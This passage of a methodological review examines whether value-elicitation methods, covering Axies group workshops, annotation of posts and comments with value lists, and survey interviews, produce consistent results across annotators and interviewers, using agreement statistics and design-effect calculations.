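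The software can also make lists more alike. When an annotator names a value, the software suggests five similar words as keywords, and anyone who picks the same name gets the same suggestions. Some agreement between groups could come from these suggestions rather than from the comments.

A chart helps annotators decide when to stop by showing, for each comment so far, whether they added or changed anything. They can also refine a particular value by asking for more comments close to it.

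The group then meets to merge its lists. The software presents the two most similar values, and whoever wrote each one explains it, if necessary by showing the comments that prompted it. The group can merge the two, reword them to sharpen the difference, or leave them alone. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) report in *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values* that annotators often looked at a suggested pair without changing anything and sometimes picked pairs by hand. The final list therefore depends heavily on the discussion, and a persuasive member could strongly influence which values count as separate.

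Finally, the group checks its values against five of Schwartz's six features of values. It skips the sixth, that values apply across situations, because the aim is to find values for one context. One finished entry, "mental health", has the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress, and its defining goal is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

### What the two groups found

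The annotators were four graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers, all working on topics related to values. Each group had one member with a background in technology and policy and two with a background in computing. Both groups worked on both consultations and took 105 to 120 minutes to merge each set of lists.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Covid** | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | Acceptance of misbehavior, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
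| **Energy** | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organizational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

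The two groups' final lists were similar in length, although individual annotators' lists were not. Individual energy lists averaged 12.8 values with a standard deviation of 5.2, so the longest must have been more than twice as long as the shortest. After merging, the groups had 14 and 13 values. Discussion probably evened out differences in how finely people divide up values.

The lists are not identical, and Liscio and colleagues did not expect them to be. The Covid lists have only one name in common, autonomy, so the Jaccard similarity between the sets of names is 1/19, or 0.05. The energy lists share two names, community and support, so their similarity is 2/25, or 0.08. The lists are closer in meaning. Enjoyment and pleasure look like the same value, as do regional benefits and local benefit. But Group 1's energy list includes sustainability and energy independence, and neither has an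 obvious match on Group 2's list, although the consultation was about moving to renewable energy.

To compare the lists without relying on the values' names, the researchers drew 100 comments at random from each consultation and paid online crowd workers to label them. Three workers labeled each comment using Group 1's list, and three others labeled it using Group 2's. A value counted as present in a comment if at least two of the three workers chose it. The researchers then compared each value on one list with each value on the other by the Jaccard similarity of the sets of comments in which they were present.

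This is a sensible way to match values. Each of the 52 workers whose answers the researchers kept saw only one list, so none of them could interpret a definition loosely to make the lists match. The comparison also reflects how ordinary readers understand the values, which matters if a government or company plans to show the list to the public.

Every value had a non-zero similarity with at least one value on the other list. Some of the links are obvious from the names, such as economic prosperity and economic security. A less obvious link is between planning for rainy days on one energy list and technical reliability on the other, which are both about preparing for unforeseen circumstances. Group 2's fairness corresponds to two of Group 1's values, equal opportunities and regional benefits. Liscio and colleagues infer that neither group had a value conceptually exclusive to its list.

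Splitting a value in two, as Group 1 did with fairness, can change later priorities. Suppose an analyst ranks values by how many comments they appear in, and fairness appears in 30 and the landscape in 20. Fairness ranks first on Group 2's list, but if Group 1's list divides those 30 comments into 16 for equal opportunities and 14 for regional benefits, the landscape ranks first.

### How little a non-zero link proves

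Two values have a non-zero similarity if they share just one comment out of 100. The experiment's description gives no higher minimum, and two values can easily share one comment by chance.

Imagine that every value marks 10 of the 100 comments completely at random. The chance that two given values have no comment in common is

C(90, 10) / C(100, 10) = 0.33,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* comments out of *n*. A value facing ten others would therefore miss all of them with probability 0.33¹⁰, or about 1 in 64,000. If each value marks only 3 comments, two given values have nothing in common with probability 0.91, and a value still links to at least one of ten others 60% of the time (1 − 0.91¹⁰).

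Even this calculation understates how often labels overlap by accident, because it spreads them over all 100 comments, and workers could mark a comment as not expressing any value. If only half of the comments express one, all the labels fall on those 50 and overlap by accident more often.

| Comments marked by each value | Chance of a link to at least one of ten others, labels spread over 100 comments | Same, labels spread over 50 comments |
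|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 93% | over 99% |
| 3 | 60% | 85% |

The study found that every value had a link to one on the other list, which would be impressive if all the values were rare. With lists of 11 and 9 values, each assigned to 3 of 100 comments at random, the chance that all 20 have a link is well under 1%. But if each value were assigned to 10 comments, random labels would produce the published result more than 99.9% of the time. One very broad value also makes the result much more likely. If well-being were present in 40 comments, a value assigned to 3 at random would overlap with it 79% of the time.

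*What Values should an Agent Align with?*, the longer 2022 article on Axies, shows the same weakness in real data. Twenty more crowd workers labelled the same comments with Schwartz's ten values, which did not come from these consultations. Each Schwartz value had a non-zero similarity with at least one value on each of the four Axies lists, except for conformity on Group 2's energy list, so 39 of 40 possible links were present. By the criterion used to compare the two groups, Schwartz's list would therefore nearly match theirs, even though the article describes the links as weak overall and some as negligible, too weak to conclude that the lists are the same.

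We should expect both groups' lists to overlap somewhat with Schwartz's, since his values are meant to cover most of what people care about. It is more informative to ask whether the two lists are more similar to each other than either is to his. The researchers published the similarities as shades on a colour scale and ran no statistical test on them. They acknowledge this, and *What Values should an Agent Align with?* calls for better experiments to validate the finding on consistency.

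### Noise from the crowd workers

The crowd workers' labels could also hide real matches. If both groups had come up with the same value and the same definition, but two sets of workers each found it in 20 comments with only 10 comments in common, the similarity would be 10/30, or 0.33.

The workers' agreement was low for all the lists. Fleiss' kappa was poor on average for Schwartz's values, only two of which reached a fair level. It was significantly higher for the Axies values, many of which reached a fair level and a few of which reached a substantial one. Some values came up so rarely that agreement on them was hard to assess. Low agreement is not surprising among untrained people doing a difficult task, but it limits what anyone can learn about the lists from the labels.

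Conformity, for example, appears on both Group 2's Covid list and Schwartz's list, and the workers applied both versions to the same 100 comments. Yet Schwartz's conformity had negligible similarity with every value on Group 2's list, including its conformity. Group 2 may have defined the value very differently from Schwartz, in which case matching names can hide a real difference between lists. Or the two values may be the same and the labels too noisy to show it, in which case low similarity doesn't rule out a match.

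The ratings from people with a policy background were not very stable either. For each article, the same two people rated how useful each of the 47 Axies values would be to a policy maker, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first article, care and representation averaged below 3 for their own consultation. In the second, representation did again, along with control, technological innovation and equal opportunities, but care did not. The second round also included Schwartz's values, which may have changed the raters' standards. With only two raters, a one-point change by either moves the average by half a point. Still, anyone who had used these ratings to prune the lists would have removed a different set of values each time.

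### Six similar annotators

The two groups were given the same mix of backgrounds so that neither had an advantage, but this also removed much of the variation needed to test whether the results depend on who applies the method. All six annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. They all did research related to values, so they probably knew some of the same theories and lists of values before they started.

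People from other backgrounds might list different values. Three retired farmers reading the energy comments might see several distinct values where the researchers saw one, "landscape preservation". Café owners reading the Covid comments might separate keeping a business going from keeping a job. The study doesn't show whether they would, and *What Values should an Agent Align with?* lists the effects of bigger differences in age, education and residence as an open question.

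The two consultations aren't independent tests, either. The same two groups worked on both, so if the groups happened to think alike, that would have made both pairs of lists similar.

The two lists have several close pairs, which is still some evidence that the method's results aren't arbitrary. If they were arbitrary even among similar people, the lists might have no recognisable correspondence. My reading of the table above is a poor substitute for a measurement, though, because a reader who knows that the lists are supposed to match will find matches.

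### A stronger test

Nobody appears to have published a replication since 2022. The 2022 article is not one, because it reuses the four lists from 2021.

A first step, using the data Liscio and colleagues released, would be to calculate how similar the best matches are, then shuffle the labels, find the best matches again and compare the two results. This would need no new participants. The shuffle should move labels only among comments that express some value, because otherwise it would underestimate accidental overlap, for the reason the second column of percentages above illustrates.

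A new experiment should have more groups, and more varied ones. Ten groups would give 45 pairs of lists instead of one. With at least two groups each of civil servants, local residents and campaigners, researchers could check whether lists from different kinds of people differ more than lists from the same kind. The annotators' workload would be manageable. Reading and merging took each person about three hours per consultation, so ten groups of three would need around 90 hours per consultation.

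Half of the groups could read a fixed set of comments in a fixed order, while the other half read comments chosen by the software. If the lists from the first half were much more alike, the choice of comments would account for a good part of the variation, and a designer could reduce it by having everyone read the same sample.

The similarities also need a scale. For the top of the scale, two separate sets of workers could label the comments with the same list, which gives the similarity one would see if two groups agreed perfectly. For the bottom, workers could label Covid comments with a list from the energy consultation. If the top came out at 0.45, the bottom at 0.15 and the two groups' lists at 0.35, the groups would have covered two thirds of the distance:

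(0.35 − 0.15) / (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.67.

Workers would have to label far more than 100 comments, because a value present in 3% of comments would appear only about three times in 100. Keeping the individual lists from before the merging would also let researchers compare them with the final lists and see whether discussion brings people closer to what other groups find, or only closer to each other.

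### Other ways of identifying values

Other identification methods provide less evidence, mostly because their developers were testing something else.

Value-based requirements engineering is a method for software analysts, who work out what a new system has to do. It gives them tables of values, motivations and emotions, with suggested interview questions. Analysts write down hunches about what matters to the people involved and revise them after talking to those people. Four analysts tried the method at work. One, who was interviewing scientists about a website for sharing information on research, identified privacy, ownership, collaboration and altruism. Another, who was running meetings for a European data project, identified openness, tolerance and trust. Because each analyst worked on a different project, there is no way to separate the analysts' influence on the results from that of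 the people they talked to.

The trial shows how much the use of a method can vary. The first analyst, who had little experience, followed the steps closely. Another, who had worked in the field for over ten years, wrote a list of hunches and used the website's front page mainly as a reminder. If these two had worked on the same project and produced different lists, one could argue that they had not really used the same method. Encouragingly, the inexperienced analyst expected scientists to be reluctant to share details of their research, but learned by asking them that most were happy to. Interviews have to correct analysts' initial guesses in this way if different analysts are to converge.

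Workshops add another kind of operator, the facilitator. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) developed a workshop method in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, using an app that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease and advises patients what to do. After talking to two patients and three healthcare workers, they wrote three fictional scenarios about dilemmas the app might cause. In a two-hour pilot, one facilitator used these scenarios to help three participants from the researchers' own institute identify values.

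The pilot had one facilitator and one group, so it could not test whether the results depend on who runs the method, and Ziegfeld and colleagues present the values it produced only as illustrations. But it shows how much organisers decide before participants name any values. The organisers built all three scenarios around responsibility, because this had been the main concern in the earlier discussion, and gave participants a list of common healthcare values to help them express themselves. Another team might have built its scenarios around privacy or left out the list. A test in which two facilitators used the same scenarios and list would miss any effect of these choices.

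The most useful numbers come from *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, in which 71 students on an information systems course looked for values affected by one of three products. They first answered a question inspired by utilitarianism, about the product's consequences, then one about its effects on people's character, and finally one about which of their personal principles it would support or harm. The study aimed to compare the three questions, but 24 of the students worked alone on the same product, a smart teddy bear, so their answers also show how far individuals agree when they use the same method.

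When asked about consequences, 20 of the 24 students named knowledge or education, 13 named privacy, and 8 named IT security. Fourteen values each came up in at least a fifth of the students' answers. The published percentages imply that two students picked at random would, on average, each name 5.5 of these values and have 2.4 in common. That is a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.28, and including less common values would probably lower it. Two coders had already sorted the answers into common categories, so differences in wording don't explain the low overlap.

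These students were coming up with ideas rather than reading comments, and someone who left out privacy may not have thought of it. Even so, we can use the figures to see why two groups of three might produce different lists. A third of the students named IT security. If each person has a one in three chance of noticing a value, a group of three will notice it 70% of the time, and exactly one of two such groups will notice it 42% of the time. With ten people in each group, both would almost always include it.

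Adding people to a group would not help it find values that hardly anyone in the pool thinks of. All 71 students were on the same master's programme and had attended the same introductory lectures on ethics. None of the 35 who assessed a telemedicine platform mentioned environmental sustainability. Two groups drawn from that class would have agreed in leaving it off their lists.

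## Do different annotators find the same values in the same text?

Annotators who read the same text with the same list of values usually agree only partly about which values it expresses. This is despite annotation being a part of value elicitation that should be easier than most to make independent of who does it, since the texts are already written and researchers often supply the list. In one study, annotators agreed barely more often than expected by chance. In another they agreed very closely, but they had already reviewed the same material together.

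### A thousand readers of social media posts

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans which of Schwartz's 19 values they saw in 5,211 posts from the feeds of 281 users of the social network X. A language model removed posts that would make little sense to strangers and flagged likely examples of each value. The researchers included extra flagged posts, so the sample probably expresses more values than a typical feed. Each annotator rated 30 posts, and a typical post had six annotators.

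Before they began, the annotators practised on four invented posts, each of which clearly expressed a particular value, and could not continue until they gave the right answer. They then rated four posts that, according to an earlier trial, either clearly expressed or clearly lacked one of two values, freedom of action or "face" (protecting one's public image). They needed only two right answers to stay, so this test probably excluded people who had misunderstood the task without selecting people who read posts in the same way.

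To save time, annotators narrowed down the 19 values before rating each post. They first chose whether the post emphasised outcomes for oneself or for other people and institutions, then chose a broad group of values, and then rated the individual values in that group from 0 to 6. A disagreement at an early step could therefore lead to several later ones. For example, one post was about an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator thought it was about thanking people who inspire us, and saw dependability and caring. Another thought it was about the player's success, and saw achievement. Achievement falls under outcomes for oneself and caring under outcomes for others, so the two annotators probably answered the first question differently.

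Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare how two annotators ordered the 19 values for each post. The correlation is 1 when the orders are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.201 between two annotators, and 0.260 between one annotator and the average of everyone else who had rated the post. For comparison, two people would have a correlation of 0.21 if they each marked three of the 19 values, all with the same score, and had only one of the three in common.

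The correlation can be very low even when two people agree about most values. If one person gives caring a 1 and everything else a 0, and another does the same with humility, they agree on 17 of 19 values, but their correlation is slightly below zero. If both give every value a 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, so Epstein and colleagues leave the pair out. For these reasons, they call their figures a lower bound on agreement and use them only to compare one kind of pair with another.

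The 0.201 figure may also be too high, because annotators rated some values much higher than others overall. Caring and humility averaged more than 1.2, while personal security averaged about 0.2. Even two people rating different posts would therefore tend to rank the values somewhat similarly. Researchers could measure this effect by correlating one person's ratings of one post with another person's ratings of a different post. If that correlation were 0.1, about half of the apparent agreement would have nothing to do with what the posts said.

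To see which values people disagreed about most, Epstein and colleagues measured how far each rating was from the average of other people's ratings of the same post. The average distance was 1.11 points. It was largest for caring and humility (both 1.62) and dependability (1.51), and smallest for personal security (0.41), dominance (0.65) and resources (power through wealth and possessions, 0.69).

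This order partly depends on how common each value is. Annotators gave personal security an average of 0.21, excluding posts that the researchers had picked as likely examples of it. If no two people ever saw it in the same post, the average distance would be about twice that, or 0.42, and the actual distance was almost the same. The distance seems to be low because people rarely saw personal security in a post, so it isn't evidence that they agreed about which posts contained it.

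Everyone who rated a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible saw concern for all people in it, and nobody saw tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some found in the reminder not to judge people by appearances. Annotators also disagreed about a post on a magnetic storm. One saw care for others because the writer had shared useful information, while another thought about the northern lights and saw humility and love of nature. Annotators asked how far a post "reflects" a value can consider either the act of posting or what the post describes.

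### Do annotators see their own values?

For 8 of the 19 values, annotators who held the value more strongly were more likely to mark it in posts: dominance, resources, achievement, freedom of thought, freedom of action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Republicans were more likely to see hedonism, freedom of thought, freedom of action, stimulation, humility and care for nature. Age mattered only for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting other people.

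Projection would be a serious problem for value elicitation because averaging across annotators does not remove a tendency they share. Suppose a city has consulted its residents about policing and hires retired police officers to read the comments. If the officers care more about security than most people do, they may find it in more comments than other readers would. Security would then rank too high, however many officers the city hired.

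The evidence for projection is only suggestive. With more than 32,000 sets of ratings, even a small effect can be statistically significant. Some people may also choose high numbers on any scale, so they would rate their own values highly and see values everywhere without projecting anything. The results fit this explanation too, since there were many significant links between holding one value and seeing a different one. And projection doesn't seem to explain the largest disagreements, because caring, humility and dependability are not among the eight values.

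Some of the differences between annotators are predictable. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts, and Epstein and colleagues used the results to choose 25 questions that best captured how people differ. One asks how far a post about getting the nice plates out for the holidays reflects pleasure. After the main task, every annotator answered all 25. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict each person's ratings from these answers and from a language model's estimate of the average rating. On posts outside the training data, the predictions correlated with the person's actual ratings at 0.334.

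That is well above the 0.201 between two people, but most of the improvement comes from the estimate of the average, which contains no single person's quirks. This estimate alone correlated with individual ratings at 0.294, and the 25 answers added only 0.040. Random slips can't be predicted from a person's answers to other questions, so at least a small part of the disagreement probably comes from lasting differences in how people read posts or use the scale. The model had already learned from other ratings by the same annotators, so the test doesn't show how well it would work for new ones.

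### Longer lists and looser instructions

Pretnar Žagar's *Agree to Disagree* describes an experiment in which members of a research project on automated decision-making looked for 67 values in excerpts from parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI. They had drawn up their own list because established lists such as Schwartz's lacked values like privacy and trustworthiness. There were 140 excerpts in seven sets, but only the Finnish and Slovenian sets, with 20 excerpts each, had more than one annotator. Each annotator worked alone and could assign up to three values to an excerpt. Pretnar Žagar calculated three measures of agreement and called the results "abysmal". Cohen's kappa for the Finnish excerpts was fair (above 0.2), and every other score was poor.

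She suggests four causes, starting with the length of the list. There are 50,184 ways to choose up to three values out of 67, so two annotators are very unlikely to choose the same combination by chance. But the list's length can't explain a low kappa, because kappa already subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is smaller for a longer list.

A better explanation is that long lists tend to contain near-synonyms, such as compassion and empathy. Suppose two annotators find kindness towards people who suffer in the same 20 texts out of 100, and each randomly labels half of them compassion and the other half empathy. Each marks compassion in 10 texts, and typically 5 of these are the same, so kappa for compassion is 0.44. If the list had contained only one of the two words, kappa would have been 1.

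Annotators also differed in how readily they assigned values. One left 7 of 20 excerpts without a value, and another assigned values to most of those seven. So for at least a fifth of the excerpts, these two disagreed about whether to assign any value at all.

Finally, the annotators disagreed about whose values to mark. In a 2017 debate in the British Parliament, Kemi Badenoch said that many members saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, but asked them to think of people like her, who hate driving. An annotator who marks only the speaker's values might choose efficiency and convenience. Another might add autonomy and safety as values of the members she was answering. An annotator could also mark independence for both sides, since driverless cars might seem to take it away or to provide it.

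In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five computer science students to label the values in 50 comments from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, and found close to zero agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.014). The students used a list of 54 values based on Schwartz's, which the researchers then combined into 20 broader ones. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because the same students reached a kappa of 0.51 when they labelled the same comments by topic. They agreed much less about sentiment (0.17) and hardly at all about emotions (0.004).

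The instructions probably contributed to the low agreement, because the researchers reminded the students that their judgments were subjective and should reflect their own perspectives. That reminder makes sense in a study of individual differences. The general list of values may also have contributed. In the tests of Axies, crowd workers also agreed poorly about Schwartz's values and better about values drawn from the comments themselves.

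Dobrinoiu and colleagues also tried to predict each student's choices with a language model. They scored its predictions from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed values and wrongly included ones. Given only the comment, the model scored 0.22 on average. When it also received the student's labels for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, on that comment and nine similar ones, the average rose to 0.35. The students may have had consistent ways of reading, as the annotators of social media posts seem to have had, or the labels may simply have helped the model interpret the comments. The researchers didn't try giving the model another student's labels, which could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

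Agreement was better in Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of several thousand arguments on controversial topics that crowd workers labelled with the same kind of list. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight common values, using labels from the four of 39 annotators whose work overlapped most. Fleiss' kappa was fair for achievement, societal security and concern for all people, moderate for resources, personal security and caring, and substantial for dependability. These four annotators were among the busiest, so they may have been more practised than the rest.

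The annotators still interpreted some arguments very differently. For the argument that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas, one annotator marked universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone a chance, and another marked achievement and personal security. Annotators also differed in how many values they marked. For an argument about entrapment, three annotators marked the same value, but one of them marked at least three more.

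Dependability had the highest agreement in these data but was one of the most disputed values in the study of social media posts, so it would be a mistake to treat some values as inherently clear and others as inherently disputed. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that achievement causes more disagreement than universalism because it depends more on personal experience and goals. That may be true, but they base it on how often annotators disagreed, and annotators had more opportunities to disagree about achievement, which has 2,948 labels, than about concern for all people, which has 1,669. Measured by kappa, agreement on both values is only fair.

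### Close agreement in a prepared team

*MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement. Eight annotators judged how far 600 items, each a picture and a text, supported or violated six values: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.757 for justice to 0.878 for development. Kappa corrects for chance, so the annotators can't have reached these figures just by giving most items a 0.

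The annotators had a detailed guide that defined 12 indicators for each value, such as gender justice and historical justice, and explained how to score the value from −2 (strongly violates) to 2 (strongly supports). It also covered how to treat negation, which Pretnar Žagar's colleagues had left open. An item that mentions a violation of a value but opposes that violation counts as supporting the value. For example, a report that condemns a massacre would score positively for peace.

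But the guide may not be the main reason for the agreement. The eight annotators had already reviewed a set of 1,157 items, correcting labels from three AI models and discussing disputed cases until a senior annotator decided. They then separately scored 600 items from the same set. They couldn't see the models' labels this time, but they may well have remembered the discussions. The two people who rated the usefulness of the Axies values also agreed more after they had talked. Testing how well the guide works would require the eight annotators to score new items and a second team to score the same items using only the guide.

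The three AI models' results are a hint of how the second team might do. The models worked from the same definitions without discussion, and their average Fleiss' kappa with one another was only 0.29. People might do better, but the items were evidently not clear enough for everyone using the guide to score them alike.

The high figures also apply only to the six broad values. Zhao and colleagues do not report the human annotators' agreement on the 72 indicators, which would be a fairer comparison with the 67 values in the parliamentary speeches. Some indicators are hard to tell apart, such as intergenerational equity (balancing present and future interests) and intergenerational justice (the current generation's responsibility for the future).

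### Why some studies find more agreement

| Study | What annotators chose from | Annotators compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 19 values, rated from 0 to 6 | about 6 per post, from a pool of 1,079 | rank correlation of 0.20 between two people |
| Pretnar Žagar | 67 values, up to three per excerpt | two or more | poor, except for one fair kappa |
| Dobrinoiu and colleagues | 54 values combined into 20, any number per comment | 5 | Fleiss' kappa of 0.01 |
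| Homayounirad and colleagues | 54 values, one to five per argument | 4 | Fleiss' kappa from fair to substantial |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 values, scored from −2 to 2 | 8 | Fleiss' kappa from 0.76 to 0.88 |

These studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters most. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combined results from 96 annotation studies and found that reported agreement depended on, among other things, the number of categories, the number of annotators, whether and how intensively the annotators were trained, and the purpose of the annotation. However, the studies covered word meanings and speech transcription, where there is more of a right answer than with values. The studies also reported percentage agreement, which doesn't correct for chance.

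The number of values probably affects agreement, but reducing it isn't enough. Dobrinoiu and colleagues reduced 54 values to 20 and still found almost no agreement. Merging values removes disagreements over near-synonyms, such as compassion and empathy, but it doesn't help if one reader sees security where another sees self-direction. Merging also loses information. An analyst who merges landscape preservation and sustainability to improve agreement can no longer tell a council which of the two its residents care about more, even though the council may need to know this when deciding about wind turbines.

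Agreement also depends on the rules for choosing values. In Zhao and colleagues' study, annotators had to score all six values for every item, with 0 meaning that a value was irrelevant, so they couldn't disagree simply because one of them forgot to consider freedom. Limiting the number of values can create disagreement. If two people see the same four values in a speech but each must pick three at random, they will pick the same three only a quarter of the time.

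Annotators' training varies widely. The annotators of social media posts practised on four clear examples and then worked alone on posts that were often ambiguous. A few clear examples can teach someone what humility means, but not how to tell whether a post about invisible disabilities expresses it. Zhao and colleagues' annotators spent several days reviewing real items and discussing the hard ones, where people need the most guidance.

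The annotators' backgrounds don't explain why some studies found more agreement than others. The five students, who barely agreed about values, were all European computer scientists with some knowledge of language technology. The eight annotators who agreed most came from East Asia, Europe, Africa, Central Asia and the United States. Shared preparation may therefore be able to outweigh differences in background. That would help anyone who needs consistent labels, but a team's agreement might then reflect its preparation more than how other people would read the texts.

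### Which figures can be compared

The figures from these studies measure different things, so they don't belong on one scale. The rank correlation of 0.20 measures agreement on the order of values within a post, while kappa measures whether annotators pick out the same texts. If two annotators decided that every post expresses caring and nothing else, their rank correlation would be 1 for every post, but kappa for caring couldn't be calculated, because neither of them distinguished any post from any other. The labels "slight" and "fair" come from a scale designed for kappa, so they don't apply to the 0.20.

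Even two kappas may not be comparable. Homayounirad and colleagues asked whether annotators agreed that a value was present, whereas Zhao and colleagues' annotators also had to agree on a score. Fleiss' kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same as one between −2 and 2. A weighted kappa, which counts small differences less, ranges from 0.855 to 0.934 for the same annotators and items. Both figures are correct, but comparing one study's weighted kappa with another's unweighted one will show a difference that may not exist.

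The same goes for comparing a person with a group. The 0.260 in the study of social media posts is higher than the 0.201 partly because an average of several people's ratings is more stable than one person's. The difference doesn't mean that anyone read the posts more carefully.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. The five students agreed more about topics than about values, and both levels of agreement were measured with Fleiss' kappa for the same students and comments. If researchers published every annotator's labels, others could calculate the same measure for several studies, although the texts and lists of values would still differ.

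A randomised experiment would be better still. Researchers could take comments from one consultation and randomly assign annotators to a long list or a short one. They could also form several small groups, with half of the groups discussing practice comments and the members of the other half working alone. Everyone would then label the same new comments separately, and a sample of annotators would label them again two weeks later to show how consistent each person is. The most important comparison would be between people from different discussion groups. If discussion raised agreement within each group but not between groups, each group would have learned its own way of reading, and the labels would still depend on which group a ministry hired.

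## Do interviewers and facilitators change the values people state?

Interviewers change the values people state. Their effect on any one answer is usually small, but it can make an average over many people much less reliable, because each interviewer brings the same habits to every interview. Unlike an annotator, an interviewer can change what a person says as well as misread it.

Suppose a council sends interviewers to ask residents about wind turbines. A resident may say more about the climate to a student than to a retired farmer. The wording of the questions also matters, because "What about the view?" picks a subject that "Anything else?" would have left to the resident. The interviewer then decides what to write down, and may reduce two minutes about floods, grandchildren and electricity bills to "worried about the future". Later, a coder files that phrase under sustainability or family.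 The coder has the same problem as an annotator, but works from a text that the interviewer has already shortened.

As early as 1929, Rice observed that interviewers used their own frameworks to interpret the situation of homeless people, as Beullens and Loosveldt (2016) recount in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*. There is now considerable evidence on basic interviewer characteristics such as gender and race, but according to Stefkovics (2023), in *The association between the interviewers' and the respondents' political attitudes*, much less is known about interviewers' beliefs.

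Interviewers also influence who takes part. West and Blom's research synthesis, *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (2017), covers how interviewers differ in contacting and recruiting people, as well as in measuring and processing their answers. If one interviewer is better at persuading busy parents to talk, her results will reflect more of what busy parents care about, even if she never influences an answer.

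### What surveys have found

Survey researchers measure how much answers depend on the interviewer with the intra-interviewer correlation, ρ, the share of the variance in answers that lies between interviewers. *Interviewer Effects on Latent Constructs in Survey Research* (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2014) reports that most published figures are between 0 and 0.05, with some above 0.10.

The European Social Survey has much higher figures in some countries. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016) averaged ρ over 48 questions in each of 36 countries. The average was 0.02 in Finland in all six rounds of the survey, between 0.03 and 0.06 in the United Kingdom, and between 0.21 and 0.26 in Ukraine. If people's answers to a question on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, a ρ of 0.02 means that interviewers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.28 points, even if each interviewer talks to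 a huge number of people. With a ρ of 0.20, that standard deviation is 0.89 points, so two interviewers' averages could easily differ by a whole point.

These differences between countries can change over time. Spain's average fell from 0.15 in the first round to 0.05 in the sixth. Beullens and Loosveldt suggest looking at how countries select, train, pay and supervise interviewers, since the questionnaire and instructions are the same everywhere.

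The survey also includes Schwartz's values. The interviewer reads out 21 short portraits of people and asks respondents to "tell me how much each person is or is not like you", in the wording published by GESIS, a German social science institute. Respondents choose their answers from a card. *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?* (Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues, 2025) compared 29,330 intra-interviewer correlations for 984 questions from ten rounds of the survey. The correlations were higher for questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters, questions late in the interview, and questions with answer cards. The values portraits fit all three descriptions, so there is some reason to expect them to be especially open to interviewer effects.

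However, the country averages don't isolate effects on values, because only 19 of the 48 questions come from the values scale and the 2016 article gives no separate figure for them. Interviewers also did not always ask these questions in the survey's early rounds. *JRA1 deliverable 3* (2024), a document on the survey's methods, describes a supplementary questionnaire containing the values scale, which interviewers either went through after the main interview or left for respondents to fill in alone. Respondents who filled it in alone couldn't react to an interviewer's voice, although the interviewer still influenced whether they took part.

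Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, have since adapted the scale so that people can complete it without an interviewer. They also replaced the separate versions for men and women with gender-neutral wording, so comparing new answers with old ones won't isolate the interviewer's influence.

### The design effect

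A correlation of 0.02 is too small to matter for a single answer, but whether it matters for an average depends on how many people each interviewer talks to.

Suppose *n* people answer a question, their answers have variance σ², and each interviewer questions *m* people. The variance of the sum of all answers contains σ² for each person, plus a covariance of ρσ² for every ordered pair of people who had the same interviewer. There are *n*(*m* − 1) such pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

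Var = (σ² / *n*) · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. With 50 interviews per interviewer and ρ = 0.02, it is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the variance nearly doubles. A thousand interviews by 20 interviewers then give about as much information as 505 independent answers. If 100 interviewers did ten interviews each, the design effect would be only 1.18, and the thousand interviews would be equivalent to about 850 independent answers.

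Adding respondents without adding interviewers eventually stops helping. As *m* grows, the equivalent number of independent answers approaches the number of interviewers divided by ρ. For 20 interviewers and ρ = 0.02, that limit is 1,000, however many people they interview.

Beullens and Loosveldt's 2014 figures show how much this can matter in practice. The last two columns below contain the results of applying the formula to their median ρ for 101 attitude questions in the survey's fifth round, assuming equal interviewer workloads within each country.

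| Country | Respondents | Interviews per interviewer | Median ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1,878 | 15 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 1,470 |
| Netherlands | 1,833 | 12 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 1,390 |
| Spain | 1,885 | 28 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 650 |
| Greece | 2,715 | 20 | 0.22 | 5.1 | 530 |

Greece had the most respondents but the least information about the average answer. An analyst who ignored interviewer effects would conclude that it had the most information. Ignoring these effects seems to be normal practice. Beullens and Loosveldt found no article that took them into account among 221 from 2013 that used the survey for substantive research.

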